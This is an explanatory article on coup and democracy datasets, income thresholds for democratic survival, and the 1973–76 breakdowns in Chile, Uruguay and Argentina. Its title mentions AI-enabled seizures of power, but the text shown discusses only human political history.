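# Why wealthy, established democracies have rarely fallen to coups, and what that record says about AI-enabled seizures of power

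## What counts as a coup, a consolidated democracy and a wealthy country?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of power by people who already serve the state, most often army officers. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global register at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful and 408 failed coups between 1945 and early 2026. Very few of them took place in rich countries with a long record of democracy. In the 1990s, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen, by coup or by any other route, in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Scholars still disagree about the reasons for this pattern and about how much it can prove.

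Whether an event is an exception to the record depends on how one defines a coup, a democracy and a wealthy country. Researchers have defined each in more than one way.

### Coup, self-coup, incumbent takeover, breakdown

Democratic breakdown is any change from democracy to non-democracy, whatever the cause. Norway's democracy broke down in 1940 because Germany invaded. In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state apparatus remove the sitting executive, as the Chilean armed forces removed President Salvador Allende in September 1973. A coup can cause a democratic breakdown, but coups also happen in dictatorships, so many entries on a list of coups are not democratic breakdowns.

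In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a leader who already holds office breaks the law to stay there or to get rid of the bodies that check him. Mauceri describes a well-known case in *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori suspended constitutional rule, blaming a guerrilla insurgency, corrupt parties and a Congress that held up his economic program. The armed forces backed him, and the move was popular.

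An incumbent takeover occurs when an elected government ends democracy, whether quickly or slowly. Fujimori did this almost overnight in Peru, so his takeover was also a self-coup. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez and then Nicolás Maduro took more than a decade, gradually bending courts, broadcasters and election rules in their favor, and it is hard to name the day democracy ended.

Some events fit more than one category. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament, scrapped the constitution and suspended supreme court justices, and the military then removed him. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, codes this as an incumbent takeover because he goes by whichever change came first. A researcher who went by the last change would count it as a coup.

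### How researchers count coups

Most political scientists who study coups follow Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, in defining a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive.

The perpetrators must come from within the state, but they can be civilians. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the army. Powell and Thyne count the attempt. They argue that a military-only rule would skew the data toward successes, since civilians often start coups and the army later decides whether they succeed. Overthrows by rebels, crowds or foreign armies do not qualify, so Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 counts as an invasion. Iran in 1953 does qualify, because Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq, even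 if they would probably not have done so without the CIA.

Powell and Thyne count an act as a coup only if it targets the chief executive. When the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign in 1959, Frondizi himself stayed, so the event doesn't qualify. The act must also be illegal, which excludes the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. Finally, it must be overt. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumors, partly because newspapers miss many and partly because governments invent some to justify a crackdown.

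Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who pushed Mikhail Gorbachev aside for three days in 1991 failed. They admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered judging success by whether the plotters had installed the government they wanted, but rejected the idea because nobody can reliably know what plotters want. Because of the seven-day rule, they entered an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, provisionally and gave themselves a week to code the outcome. Their current wording also lets the plotters' "agents" hold power on their behalf, which covers officers who install a civilian leader.

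The Cline Center defines coups more broadly. The center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) lists five requirements: someone who starts the event, a target with real control over national policy, a credible threat to that target's hold on power, illegal or irregular means, and organization. The target can be a legislature or a high court as well as a president, and the perpetrators can be outsiders. The dataset also counts plans that the authorities thwart before anyone acts. It labels these "conspiracies", and they make up 281 of the 1,161 events in the current version.

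Fujimori's 1992 seizure of power in Peru was not a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules, because he was already the sitting executive and nobody was trying to unseat him. They removed 52 such self-coups while building their dataset. The Cline Center includes cases like Fujimori's as "auto-coups", in which a chief executive illegally takes over the powers of other branches or renders them powerless. Its broader definition also allowed its researchers to code the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 as an attempted coup. Of the 94 events the Cline Center added in its January 2025 release, 66 were cases that Powell and Thyne had rejected.

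Excluding self-coups, also called auto-coups, removes a rare kind of event that usually succeeds. Ciciora, in *Why was the Jan. 6 assault on the US Capitol considered an 'auto-coup d'état'?*, quotes figures from Scott Althaus, the Cline Center's director. Only 40 of the 975 events then in the data were auto-coups, but 75 percent of attempted auto-coups succeeded, compared with 56 percent of attempted military coups and 16 percent of attempts by dissidents. The sample is small, and the success rate may be inflated because a president who tries to overstep and quietly backs down may never be counted. Still, leaders already in power do seem to have an advantage. Zhu (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses a different definition, based on leaders who refuse to hand over power when their term requires it, and finds 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, of which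 87 succeeded. That success rate, 79 percent, is close to the Cline Center's, though Zhu counts nearly three times as many cases.

These datasets are not independent, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had worked separately. The Cline Center built on Powell and Thyne's list, among others. The Center for Systemic Peace, a US research body with its own coup list, checked that list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added cases as a result.

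### How researchers decide what is a democracy

Przeworski and his colleagues wanted a rule that left little to judgment. They code a country as a democracy in a given year if voters choose the chief executive (directly or through a parliament), voters choose the legislature, and more than one party competes. Even if a country meets these conditions, they code it as a dictatorship if the ruling party has been in power for more than two terms and has never lost an election, since nobody can tell whether it would leave office if it lost. Singapore, which is rich and holds regular elections, fails this test. Botswana also failed it for decades, though most observers regarded it as democratic. In 2024 Botswana's ruling party lost an election and left office, so by the rule's logic the country's earlier years now look democratic.

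Other measures use a scale. The Polity project scores each country from −10 to +10 on criteria such as political competition and limits on the executive, and researchers usually call a country democratic at 6 or above. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, asks country experts to rate many features of political life, for some countries back to 1789, and sorts regimes into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records when a country first met each of an ordered series of conditions, up to competitive elections in which virtually all adults may vote. Freedom House, an American organization, rates political rights and civil liberties, and scholars often treat the countries it labels "free" as the democracies.

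Treisman finds that the measures of democracy agree fairly well: Polity's scores correlate at 0.86 with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy and at 0.75 with the Lexical Index's top category. The correlation with the Lexical Index is lower because Polity's coders gave high scores to some countries that barred much of the population from voting, a difference that matters for early cases. The measures also disagree about how many democracies there are. Around 2020, 66 percent of countries qualified on the Lexical Index, 61 percent on Polity, 52 percent on V-Dem and 42 percent under Freedom House's "free" label.

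The choice of measure changes the list of breakdowns, since a breakdown is any fall below the measure's threshold for democracy. A country that slips from 6 to 5 on Polity counts the same as one that has a violent military coup. Polity's coders record a breakdown in France in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle took office during the Algerian crisis. Treisman leaves that case out because it was not a coup, an incumbent takeover, a civil war or an invasion.

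His tally of how democracies end also depends on the dataset. In Polity, coups account for 44 percent of breakdowns since the early 1800s and incumbents for 49 percent. In the Lexical Index, the figures are 51 and 39 percent. In Freedom House's data, which begin only in 1972, they are 23 and 76 percent. Much of the difference between Freedom House and the other two comes from its later start, since breakdowns by coup have become much rarer. A country that has never had a coup may still lose its democracy to an incumbent, which has recently been the more common way for democracies to end.

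### Consolidated, or lucky so far

Political scientists call a democracy consolidated when its risk of breakdown has dropped to nearly zero and stays there. Nobody can observe this risk directly, only whether a democracy has survived so far. Milan Svolik, a political scientist whose coding rules Treisman borrows, pointed out that a democracy may survive because it is consolidated, or because it is fragile and has been lucky.

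A democracy can survive for twenty years without being consolidated, as an invented example shows. A democracy's hazard is the probability that, having survived so far, it breaks down in a given year. Suppose that fifty of 100 new democracies are consolidated from the start, with a hazard of zero, and the other fifty each have a hazard of 4 percent a year. After twenty years, all fifty consolidated democracies and about 22 of the fragile ones (50 × 0.96²⁰) would survive. Roughly three in ten of the survivors would have lasted by luck, and their records so far would not distinguish them from the consolidated ones.

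In the first year, 2 of the 100 democracies fall, a hazard of 2 percent for the group. By the twenty-first year, the group's hazard has dropped to about 1.2 percent because fragile democracies have fallen and left the group, although no individual country has become safer. So when real data show that older democracies break down less often, democracy may become more stable with age, the weak ones may have fallen early, or both.

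A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose that half of 100 democracies have no risk of falling and the other half have a 4 percent risk each year. Over twenty years, about 28 fall in roughly 1,700 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That gives a base rate of about 1.6 percent a year, although no country in the group has that risk.

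Real base rates have the same weakness. Zhu counts 491 coup attempts since 1950 in over 12,000 country-years, or about 4 per 100 country-years. The share of country-years with an attempt is a little lower, because some countries had several in one year. More importantly, the reference class includes every kind of country. Zhu notes that Bolivia had 23 coups between 1950 and 1984 and Mexico had none from 1917 to 2000, so a 4 percent rate describes neither country.

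### What $6,055 is worth

The income figures behind Przeworski and Limongi's finding come from an early edition of the Penn World Table, which adjusts national incomes for local prices. Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because things like rent and haircuts cost less there. The adjusted incomes are in international dollars. An international dollar buys in any country about what one US dollar buys in the United States in the same year. Since an international dollar and a US dollar are worth the same in the United States, US inflation is the natural way to update the 1985 figure.

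The choice of price index matters. The official US consumer price index was 107.6 in 1985, 224.9 in 2011 and 313.7 in 2024. The GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything the economy produces, rose more slowly.

| Price index | Rise, 1985–2011 | $6,055 in 2011 dollars | Rise, 1985–2024 | $6,055 in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 2.09 times | about $12,700 | 2.92 times | about $17,700 |
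| GDP deflator | about 1.8 times | about $10,900 | about 2.5 times | about $15,000 |

That puts the threshold at roughly $11,000 to $13,000 in 2011 dollars and $15,000 to $18,000 in 2024 dollars. The true uncertainty is wider, because economists have since replaced the price surveys behind the 1985 figures, and the new surveys changed some countries' estimated incomes by far more than the difference between the two rows. Argentina in 1975 is also hard to use as a benchmark, because prices there more than doubled that year, which makes any correction for inflation rough.

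It is safer to compare a country's income with Argentina's 1975 income in the same edition of the same table, without converting either figure. A country within 10 or 20 percent of Argentina's figure is too close to classify. The choice of method hardly matters for today's rich democracies, because the United States, at about $86,000 per person in 2024, has roughly five times the threshold income, and even the poorest members of the European Union have about twice the threshold or more.

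## How many wealthy democracies have fallen since 1950?

Between 1950 and 1990, no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 broke down, by coup or any other means. Several have since 2000, and in nearly all of them the elected government itself ended democracy. Whether a coup has ended any democracy above that income level depends on two disputed cases, the Maldives in 2012 and Thailand in 2014.

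### The count from 1950 to 1990

Przeworski and Limongi (1997) asked in *Modernization* why rich countries are mostly democracies. Development might turn dictatorships into democracies, or democracies might arise at any level of income, for various reasons, and last longer in rich countries. They followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and classified every regime as a democracy or a dictatorship, which gave them 101 spells of democracy and 123 of dictatorship. For each income band, they divided the number of democracies that fell by the number of years democracies spent in that band.

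| Income per person in the previous year (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 0.125 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 0.057 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 0.038 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 0.019 |
| 5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Above 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,611 | 39 | 0.024 |

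A democracy in the poorest income band had a 0.125 chance of falling each year, which gives it an expected life of eight years. The rate drops with every step up in income. The only breakdown between $6,001 and $7,000 was in Argentina, where the army took power in March 1976. It is classified by the previous year's income, $6,055. Above that income, 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years and none fell, while 39 of 69 fell at or below it.

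In their text, Przeworski and Limongi put the yearly risk of breakdown for democracies with incomes above $4,000 at two in a thousand, but their table has four breakdowns in 960 years, or about four in a thousand. The lower figure fits incomes above $5,000.

The income threshold is set at the level of the richest democracy that failed, so the absence of failures above it is partly a result of where the line was drawn. The stronger evidence is that democracies have spent so many years above the threshold, and that below it the failure rate fell steadily as income rose.

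A democracy also counts as fallen if its elected leaders unconstitutionally close the legislature and rewrite the rules in their own favor. The claim is therefore much broader than one about coups alone, and easier to refute.

They also left out six countries that drew at least half of their income from oil. Most big oil exporters of that period were monarchies, so the omission probably removed few democracies, if any. Venezuela stayed in their data, where it appears as a dictatorship in 1957 with an income of $6,939. The democracy that followed was almost certainly one of the 32 that never fell before 1990.

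The pattern does not come only from old Western states. Przeworski and Limongi compared countries that were independent by 1950 with those that became independent later. Below $2,000 per person, 12 percent of democracies in the newer countries fell each year, about twice the rate in the older ones. Above $2,000, about 1.2 percent fell each year in both groups.

Dictatorships with incomes above $4,000 fell 14 times in 262 country-years, about 5 percent a year, so the record of rich democracies also doesn't come from rich countries having stable regimes of every kind. Rich democracies survived bad economic years too. Above $7,000, income per person failed to grow in 107 of the 619 country-years, and no democracy fell in the year after. Below $1,000, democracies went through 23 such years, and five of them fell.

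### The richest failures before 1990

Nine democracies fell in countries with incomes above $3,000, and four of the nine breakdowns were Argentine, one in each income band from $3,001 to $7,000. The other five were:

| Country | Year of breakdown | Income per person (1985 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 1973 | 4,034 |
| Chile | 1973 | 3,957 |
| Suriname | 1980 | 3,923 |
| Fiji | 1987 | 3,398 |
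| Greece | 1967 | 3,176 |

Soldiers took part in all five, though in Uruguay they acted with the elected president. France in 1958 is not included because Przeworski and Limongi do not count de Gaulle's return to power as the end of a democracy.

The threshold thus depends on one country, Argentina, which Przeworski and Limongi call a "distant outlier". Without it, the threshold would be $4,034, the income of the richest other democracy to fall and two-thirds of Argentina's income in 1975. Anyone who regards Argentina as an exception may think that democracies were already fairly safe at $4,500. But Argentina broke the pattern four times in a few decades, so we cannot rule out another country like it with a higher income.

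*Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* (Przeworski 2004) extended the count to 1999. By then 35 democracies had spent a total of about 1,000 years above the threshold, and none had fallen. The risks for poorer democracies were somewhat lower than in the earlier count. Below $1,000, the yearly risk of falling was 0.089, which means an expected life of about eleven years. The expected life was about twenty-seven years between $1,001 and $3,000, and about sixty-one years from there up to $6,055.

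### Coups counted apart from other breakdowns

John Londregan and Keith Poole studied only coups, in 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Their 1990 article describes a "coup trap", in which one coup makes the next more likely. Przeworski and Limongi, who cite the article's result as a parallel to their own, report that coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the wealthiest, and less likely when the economy was growing. Since the sample includes dictatorships as well as democracies, the result suggests that wealth goes with fewer coups under either kind of regime.

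*The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik, 2014) counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were takeovers by elected leaders, six happened in civil wars and two in popular uprisings.

His paper *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) uses a change-point model to test for consolidation. If democracies consolidate, their yearly risk of breakdown should drop sharply at some age and stay down. The model estimates from survival records whether and when this drop occurs, separately for coups and incumbent takeovers.

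Svolik finds that a democracy's yearly risk of a coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades. At the higher rate, a democracy has a 54 percent chance of going twenty years without a coup, and at the lower rate about 90 percent. He compares coups to a childhood disease. He finds no such drop in the risk of a takeover by an incumbent leader.

If an annual risk of 1 in 200 stayed constant, about four in ten old democracies would fall to a coup within a century. But that risk is an average over those of all incomes, and the rich ones have done far better. Part of the drop in risk may also be because fragile democracies fell early.

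Income, unlike age, seems to protect democracies against both coups and incumbent takeovers. In Treisman's models using Polity scores, each 2.7-fold rise in income per person cuts the risk of a coup that ends democracy by about 55 percent and the risk of an incumbent takeover by about 44 percent. Estimates from Freedom House's data, which cover a shorter period, also show lower risks at higher incomes but are too imprecise to be statistically significant.

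### Breakdowns above the threshold since 2000

The count for this century is less clear because researchers use different measures of democracy and different income tables. Treisman's 2021 draft names the richest breakdown under each measure and gives incomes in 2011 dollars, which put the Argentine threshold at roughly $11,000 to $13,000. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* uses 2018 dollars, puts Argentina at $13,600, and finds four breakdowns above that level. Together the two lists contain seven countries.

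| Country and year | Who brought the change about | Income per person | Measure that records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2004 | Incumbent | Above $13,600 (2018 dollars) | Freedom House |
| Venezuela, 2008 | Incumbent | Above $13,600 (2018 dollars) | Freedom House, Lexical Index |
| Malaysia, 2014 | Incumbent | $22,000 (2011 dollars) | Polity |
| Thailand, 2014 | Army | Above $13,600 (2018 dollars), disputed | Freedom House |
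| Poland, 2016 | Incumbent | $25,000 (2011 dollars) | V-Dem (liberal democracy only) |
| Turkey, 2016 or 2018 | Incumbent | $26,600 (2018 dollars) or $19,000 (2011 dollars) | Freedom House, Lexical Index |
| Hungary, 2018 | Incumbent | $26,000 (2011 dollars) | Freedom House, V-Dem |

Some of these cases would not count as breakdowns under Przeworski and Limongi's 1997 rules. They classified Malaysia as a dictatorship from independence because its ruling coalition had never lost an election, so by their rules it was not a democracy that could break down in 2014. V-Dem downgraded Poland from a liberal to an electoral democracy, so it still counted as a democracy, and in 2023 Polish voters put the governing party out of office. Russia is also doubtful, since no sitting president there had ever lost an election.

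Hungary is harder to classify. Freedom House stopped rating it "free" and V-Dem called it an electoral autocracy, but *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) pointed out that only one major research team had gone that far. Coders may also have become stricter, and according to *Global Challenges to Democracy*, a review of the debate, such shifts in standards may bias the record.

Polity's data include an even richer case, the United States, which Polity's coders moved below their threshold for democracy in 2020. Its income per person was then about $55,000 in 2011 dollars, more than twice Hungary's. Treisman excludes this case, arguing that the coding contradicts Polity's own criteria and earlier practice. The United States remained a democracy by Przeworski and Limongi's test, because the sitting president lost the election and left office in January 2021.

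That leaves Venezuela and Turkey, where governments had lost elections and handed over power before the takeovers. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan survived a coup attempt in July 2016 and then cracked down on the opposition, the universities and the press. Brownlee and Miao estimate that Turkey was 70 percent richer than Argentina had been in 1975 after adjusting for local prices, but only 23 percent richer at market exchange rates. The Wilson Center's figure for Turkey is nearly double Argentina's. All three comparisons put Turkey clearly above the line, which is enough to refute the claim that no democracy falls above it.

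Brownlee and Miao still find a strong effect of wealth. They analyzed 235 spells of democracy between 1920 and 2019, covering 5,563 country-years. Their measure of wealth excludes oil income, which lowers the figures for Venezuela and Russia and probably helps explain why they name only Turkey and the Maldives as exceptions. They estimate that an average electoral democracy of this century has slightly better than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years at an income of $1,000 per person. The chance is 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. On these estimates, the chance of survival rises gradually with income, with no sudden change at Argentina's 1975 level.

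They also find that since 2000, the yearly chance of a coup against a democracy has dropped by about 0.9 percentage points, while that of an executive takeover has risen by 0.6. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, the published version of his study, Treisman (2023) likewise concludes that recent losses are not unusual by historical standards. He traces them mostly to the low incomes and young institutions of the countries that became democracies late in the twentieth century.

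### Coups above the threshold

As of September 2022, Brownlee and Miao knew of no military coup against a democracy above the Argentine threshold, though they thought the Thai coup of May 2014 came close. The Wilson Center fellow, using different income data, puts Thailand above the threshold. The two countries' incomes are close enough that whether Thailand is above it depends on the choice of data.

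The Maldives, a small island state whose economy depends largely on tourism, held its first competitive presidential election in 2008. In February 2012, opposition forces pushed out the elected president, Mohamed Nasheed, after a power struggle. Brownlee and Miao judge that democracy had already broken down during that struggle, and they place the event on the border between a coup and an executive takeover. A national commission of inquiry later found the transfer of power lawful, while Nasheed maintained that it was a coup.

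Neither country had been a democracy for long. Thailand had returned to elected government only at the end of 2007, after an earlier coup. Venezuela is closer to an example of a coup in an old and fairly rich democracy. Officers removed President Hugo Chávez in April 2002, but he was back in office within about two days, so the attempt counts as failed under the usual seven-day rule.

Coups have become more frequent again since 2020, but outside the wealthy democracies. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. In Chad in 2021, generals installed the son of a president who had died in battle. Several of these coups, including ones in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, removed elected governments. All of these countries except Gabon had incomes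 below half the threshold, where one would expect coups based on the 1997 table.

Gabon, an oil exporter, had an income of around $20,000 per person, well above the line. But one family had held the presidency since 1967, and Przeworski and Limongi had already listed Gabon among the rich dictatorships, with an income of $6,969 per person in 1976. Niger, where there was another attempt in August 2026, is among the poorest countries in the world and was already under military rule.

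Sitting leaders also tried to seize power in these years. In Tunisia, which is somewhat below the income threshold, President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021 and went on to rule by decree. In South Korea, which is far above it, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, but the National Assembly forced him to lift it within hours.

The 1997 finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. Since 1950, no coup has ended a democracy that was both clearly richer than Argentina in 1975 and more than twenty years old. Both conditions matter. Chile and Uruguay had long democratic histories when they fell but were poorer, while Thailand and the Maldives were near or above Argentina's 1975 income but had young democracies. The rule covers only coups. Elected leaders have ended democracy in Turkey and Venezuela and, on some measures, in Hungary, where income was about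 twice Argentina's 1975 level.

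## Why did Chile, Uruguay and Argentina fall between 1973 and 1976?

Chile and Uruguay had been democracies for decades when they fell in 1973, at about two-thirds of the threshold income. Argentina, whose income set the threshold, had been a democracy for less than three years when it fell in 1976.

### Chile

In September 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist from the Socialist Party, won a three-way presidential race with 36.3 percent of the vote. Because nobody had a majority, the constitution left the choice to Congress, which approved him by 153 votes to 35. Popular Unity, his coalition of Socialists, Communists and smaller parties, nationalized the copper mines, took over many private firms and sped up land reform. It also raised wages while holding prices down, and for a year the economy boomed. Then goods ran short. The government printed money to cover its deficits, and by the middle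 of 1973 prices were rising at roughly 300 percent a year.

Over the same period, the centrist Christian Democrats turned against Allende. This reformist party had voted to confirm him, but by 1973 it had allied with the conservative National Party. The two parties hoped to win two-thirds of the Senate in the March 1973 elections, which might have let them impeach him. They fell short, taking 54.7 percent of the vote, while Popular Unity took 43.4 percent and gained seats. After that the opposition had no legal way to remove Allende before the 1976 election, and he had no majority to pass laws.

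On June 29, 1973, a tank regiment surrounded the presidential palace in Santiago. General Carlos Prats, the army's commander, confronted the rebels in the street, and the revolt collapsed within hours because the chiefs of all three services stayed loyal. Ten weeks later the army overthrew the government. Peter Kornbluh, a longtime critic of American policy, reconstructs those weeks from declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023).

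Truck owners began a strike in July that paralyzed the country through August. Christian Democratic leaders gave up negotiating, and CIA officers reported that many of these leaders privately thought a coup was probably necessary to stop a Marxist takeover. On August 22 the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 to accuse the government of breaking the constitution, and called on the military officers then serving as ministers to stop the violations.

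Plotters still could not line up the key regiments around Santiago while Prats, the army commander, opposed them. They were reluctant to kidnap or kill him because an attempt to kidnap his predecessor, General René Schneider, had ended in Schneider's death in 1970. Prats resigned in late August after a press campaign against him and a protest by generals' wives outside his house. Allende replaced him with General Augusto Pinochet, whom he believed to be loyal. According to a CIA informant, the plotters had thought Pinochet unsuitable, but by August 31 American military sources were reporting that the army was united behind a coup.

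The navy held the port of Valparaíso by 8 a.m. on September 11. The national police were supposed to seize Allende at home, but he reached the palace and broadcast a call for support. Tanks and jets attacked the building, and Allende shot himself early that afternoon as troops entered. The junta closed Congress, banned political parties and jailed Allende's supporters. Some Christian Democrats had hoped for a short intervention, but within six months Pinochet was attacking their party in public and refusing to set a date for civilian rule. He stayed in power until 1990.

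Inflation, shortages and Allende's program changed little between June and September. The strike made things worse, but the larger changes were that the army lost a commander willing to fight a coup and the biggest opposition party stopped defending the president's right to finish his term.

### The American part in Chile

The United States had tried to bring about a coup three years earlier. In September 1970, President Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of office and authorized $10 million to do it. In a report that Congress required, the CIA (2000) acknowledges that it worked with three groups of Chilean plotters. All three wanted to begin by kidnapping Schneider, because he insisted that the army accept any president chosen under the constitution. The CIA gave one group three submachine guns and some tear gas, which the plotters returned unused. Another group, which the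 CIA had encouraged but dropped a few days earlier, mortally wounded Schneider on October 22. His death shocked the armed forces, and the plotters shelved their plans. The agency's analysts had warned that a coup was impossible because the army was too committed to the constitution.

After Allende took office, the Americans turned to money and credit. The most detailed early account is *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report for the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies. It gives two figures for covert spending between the 1970 election and the coup, $8 million and about $7 million. The CIA later put spending during the Allende period at about $6.5 million. More than half of the money that the White House's covert-action committee approved went to opposition parties, and $1.5 million went to *El Mercurio*, the country's largest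 newspaper.

The squeeze on credit probably did more damage. Short-term American commercial credit fell from around $300 million under the previous government to around $30 million in 1972. By late that year, almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine stood idle because they lacked parts or tires. Chile did get around $600 million in credits and loans from other lenders in communist and Western countries in 1972. The committee's staff declined to judge whether foreign pressure or Chile's own troubles contributed more to Allende's fall.

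The CIA also kept informants among the plotters. In December 1971 it passed a Chilean officer a packet that included a forged letter, meant to persuade the army that Allende's police were working with Cuban intelligence against it. It also drew up lists of people to arrest in a coup, but says it never handed them over. In the spring of 1973 the CIA's officers in Santiago wanted to push the military to act, but the State Department and the agency's headquarters held them back, doubting that the army would move. When a Chilean officer asked for help on September 10, an American officer refused and forwarded the request to Washington, according to the CIA. Kornbluh's account of the same exchange includes a promise to inform Washington but no refusal.

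The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in Chile's 1973 coup. The CIA says it did not instigate the coup but probably appeared to condone it. Five days after the coup, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that they had not carried it out but that "we helped them," referring to the conditions for the coup. *Kissinger to Nixon* (2004) includes the transcript of the call.

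The evidence has gaps. According to State Department historians, Nixon and Kissinger settled much of their Chile policy in private meetings and phone calls, and aides had removed the White House taping system in July 1973. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the Ford administration tried to obstruct the Senate inquiry. The CIA withheld Nixon's daily briefings from the week of the coup until August 2023. According to the National Security Archive (2023), briefers told Nixon on September 8 that there was no evidence of a coordinated plan by the three services, yet that same day the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency warned officials in Washington that a coup was imminent. Either the briefers knew less than their colleagues, or Nixon was told more than the released papers contain.

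The records support the charge that the United States encouraged the coup and sabotaged Chile's economy, but not that it planned or carried out the coup. We can't know whether Allende would have survived without American hostility. By October 1972, American officials had concluded that the Chilean military would need no help with a coup. That conclusion was convenient for them, but it fits the events of 1970, when direct American encouragement of a coup failed against the opposition of the army command.

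### Uruguay

Uruguay's economy had stagnated since the mid-1950s, when earnings from wool and beef fell, and by 1972 inflation was close to 100 percent. The Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement, robbed banks, kidnapped officials and foreign diplomats, and killed an American police adviser in 1970. Successive governments responded with emergency powers. In September 1971, after more than a hundred guerrillas tunneled out of a prison in Montevideo, the president transferred the campaign against them from the police to the armed forces. Juan María Bordaberry, a conservative landowner, won the presidential election that November. Parliament declared a state of internal war in April 1972, and the army defeated the Tupamaros within months.

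In February 1973 Uruguay's army and air force rejected President Bordaberry's new defense minister and put troops and tanks on the streets. The navy sided with the president at first, but few civilians came out to defend him, and he gave in and accepted a National Security Council that gave the commanders a share in government. The officers then demanded that parliament lift the immunity of a senator they accused of helping the guerrillas. Parliament refused. On June 27 Bordaberry dissolved it by decree, and soldiers occupied the building. Trade unions held a general strike, which the government broke after two weeks.

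Under Powell and Thyne's rules, the closing of Uruguay's parliament in June 1973 was a self-coup, because President Bordaberry was already in office and stayed there. *Democratic Survivability in Latin America* (Mainwaring 1999) instead groups it with Chile's as one of that year's military coups. The military's conduct supports that reading, since the commanders had forced the elected president to share power in February 1973 and removed him in June 1976. But Bordaberry also had authoritarian aims of his own. He wanted to abolish political parties permanently, which the generals would not accept, and a Uruguayan court convicted him in 2010 of attacking the constitution. He and the army needed each other to close parliament, so neither category fits the case on its own.

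### Argentina

Argentine officers had overthrown governments in 1930, 1943, 1955, 1962 and 1966. After ousting President Juan Perón in 1955, they kept his party, the country's largest, out of most elections for eighteen years. Any civilian who won office under the ban did so partly because the army had barred the likely winner. Mainwaring therefore classes the governments elected under it as only semidemocratic, and finds just one full democracy in Argentina between 1940 and 1976. Przeworski and Limongi count four Argentine breakdowns because they use looser rules. Both counts include the 1976 breakdown.

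Perón came back from exile in 1973, won the presidency with about 62 percent of the vote and died in July 1974. His widow and vice president, Isabel Perón, inherited a violently divided movement. Left-wing Peronist guerrillas, the Montoneros, and a separate Marxist group, the People's Revolutionary Army, attacked soldiers and police. A death squad with ties to her closest minister murdered leftists. In June 1975 a new economy minister more than doubled the official price of the dollar and let fuel prices rise sharply. The unions, Peronism's main base of support, responded by striking against the government. Prices rose by more than 300 percent that year.

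As in Uruguay, the Argentine government gave the army the job of fighting guerrillas before the coup. It sent troops against them in the province of Tucumán in February 1975 and extended the army's mandate to the whole country in October. As in Chile, senior officers also forced out the army commander. They thought he was too close to the president, and General Jorge Videla replaced him in August. Videla stayed out of an air force revolt in December, and the revolt failed. By then the guerrillas had suffered heavy losses, so the threat they posed was shrinking when the army seized power in 1976.

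Argentine politicians could have removed Isabel Perón legally. Congress debated impeaching her but did not, and elections were due before the end of 1976. Employers shut their businesses in protest in February. A week before the coup, Ricardo Balbín, who led the main opposition party, said on television that he had no solutions to offer. On March 24 soldiers diverted the president's helicopter and arrested her, and they met almost no resistance. A national commission later documented nearly 9,000 disappearances under the junta.

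### O'Donnell's theory

Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, thought that coups like these came from economic development itself. In *Modernization and Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism* (1973) he tried to explain the coups in Brazil in 1964 and Argentina in 1966. Both countries had used tariffs to build industries that made consumer goods they had once imported. During this "easy" stage factory owners could accept higher wages, because workers bought what the factories made, and politicians such as Perón built coalitions of industrialists and unions. Growth slowed once local firms had filled the home market. The next step was to make steel, chemicals and machinery, which required foreign capital and technology. The investors who could supply these wanted low wages and predictable policy, and organized workers could block both through strikes and at the polls.

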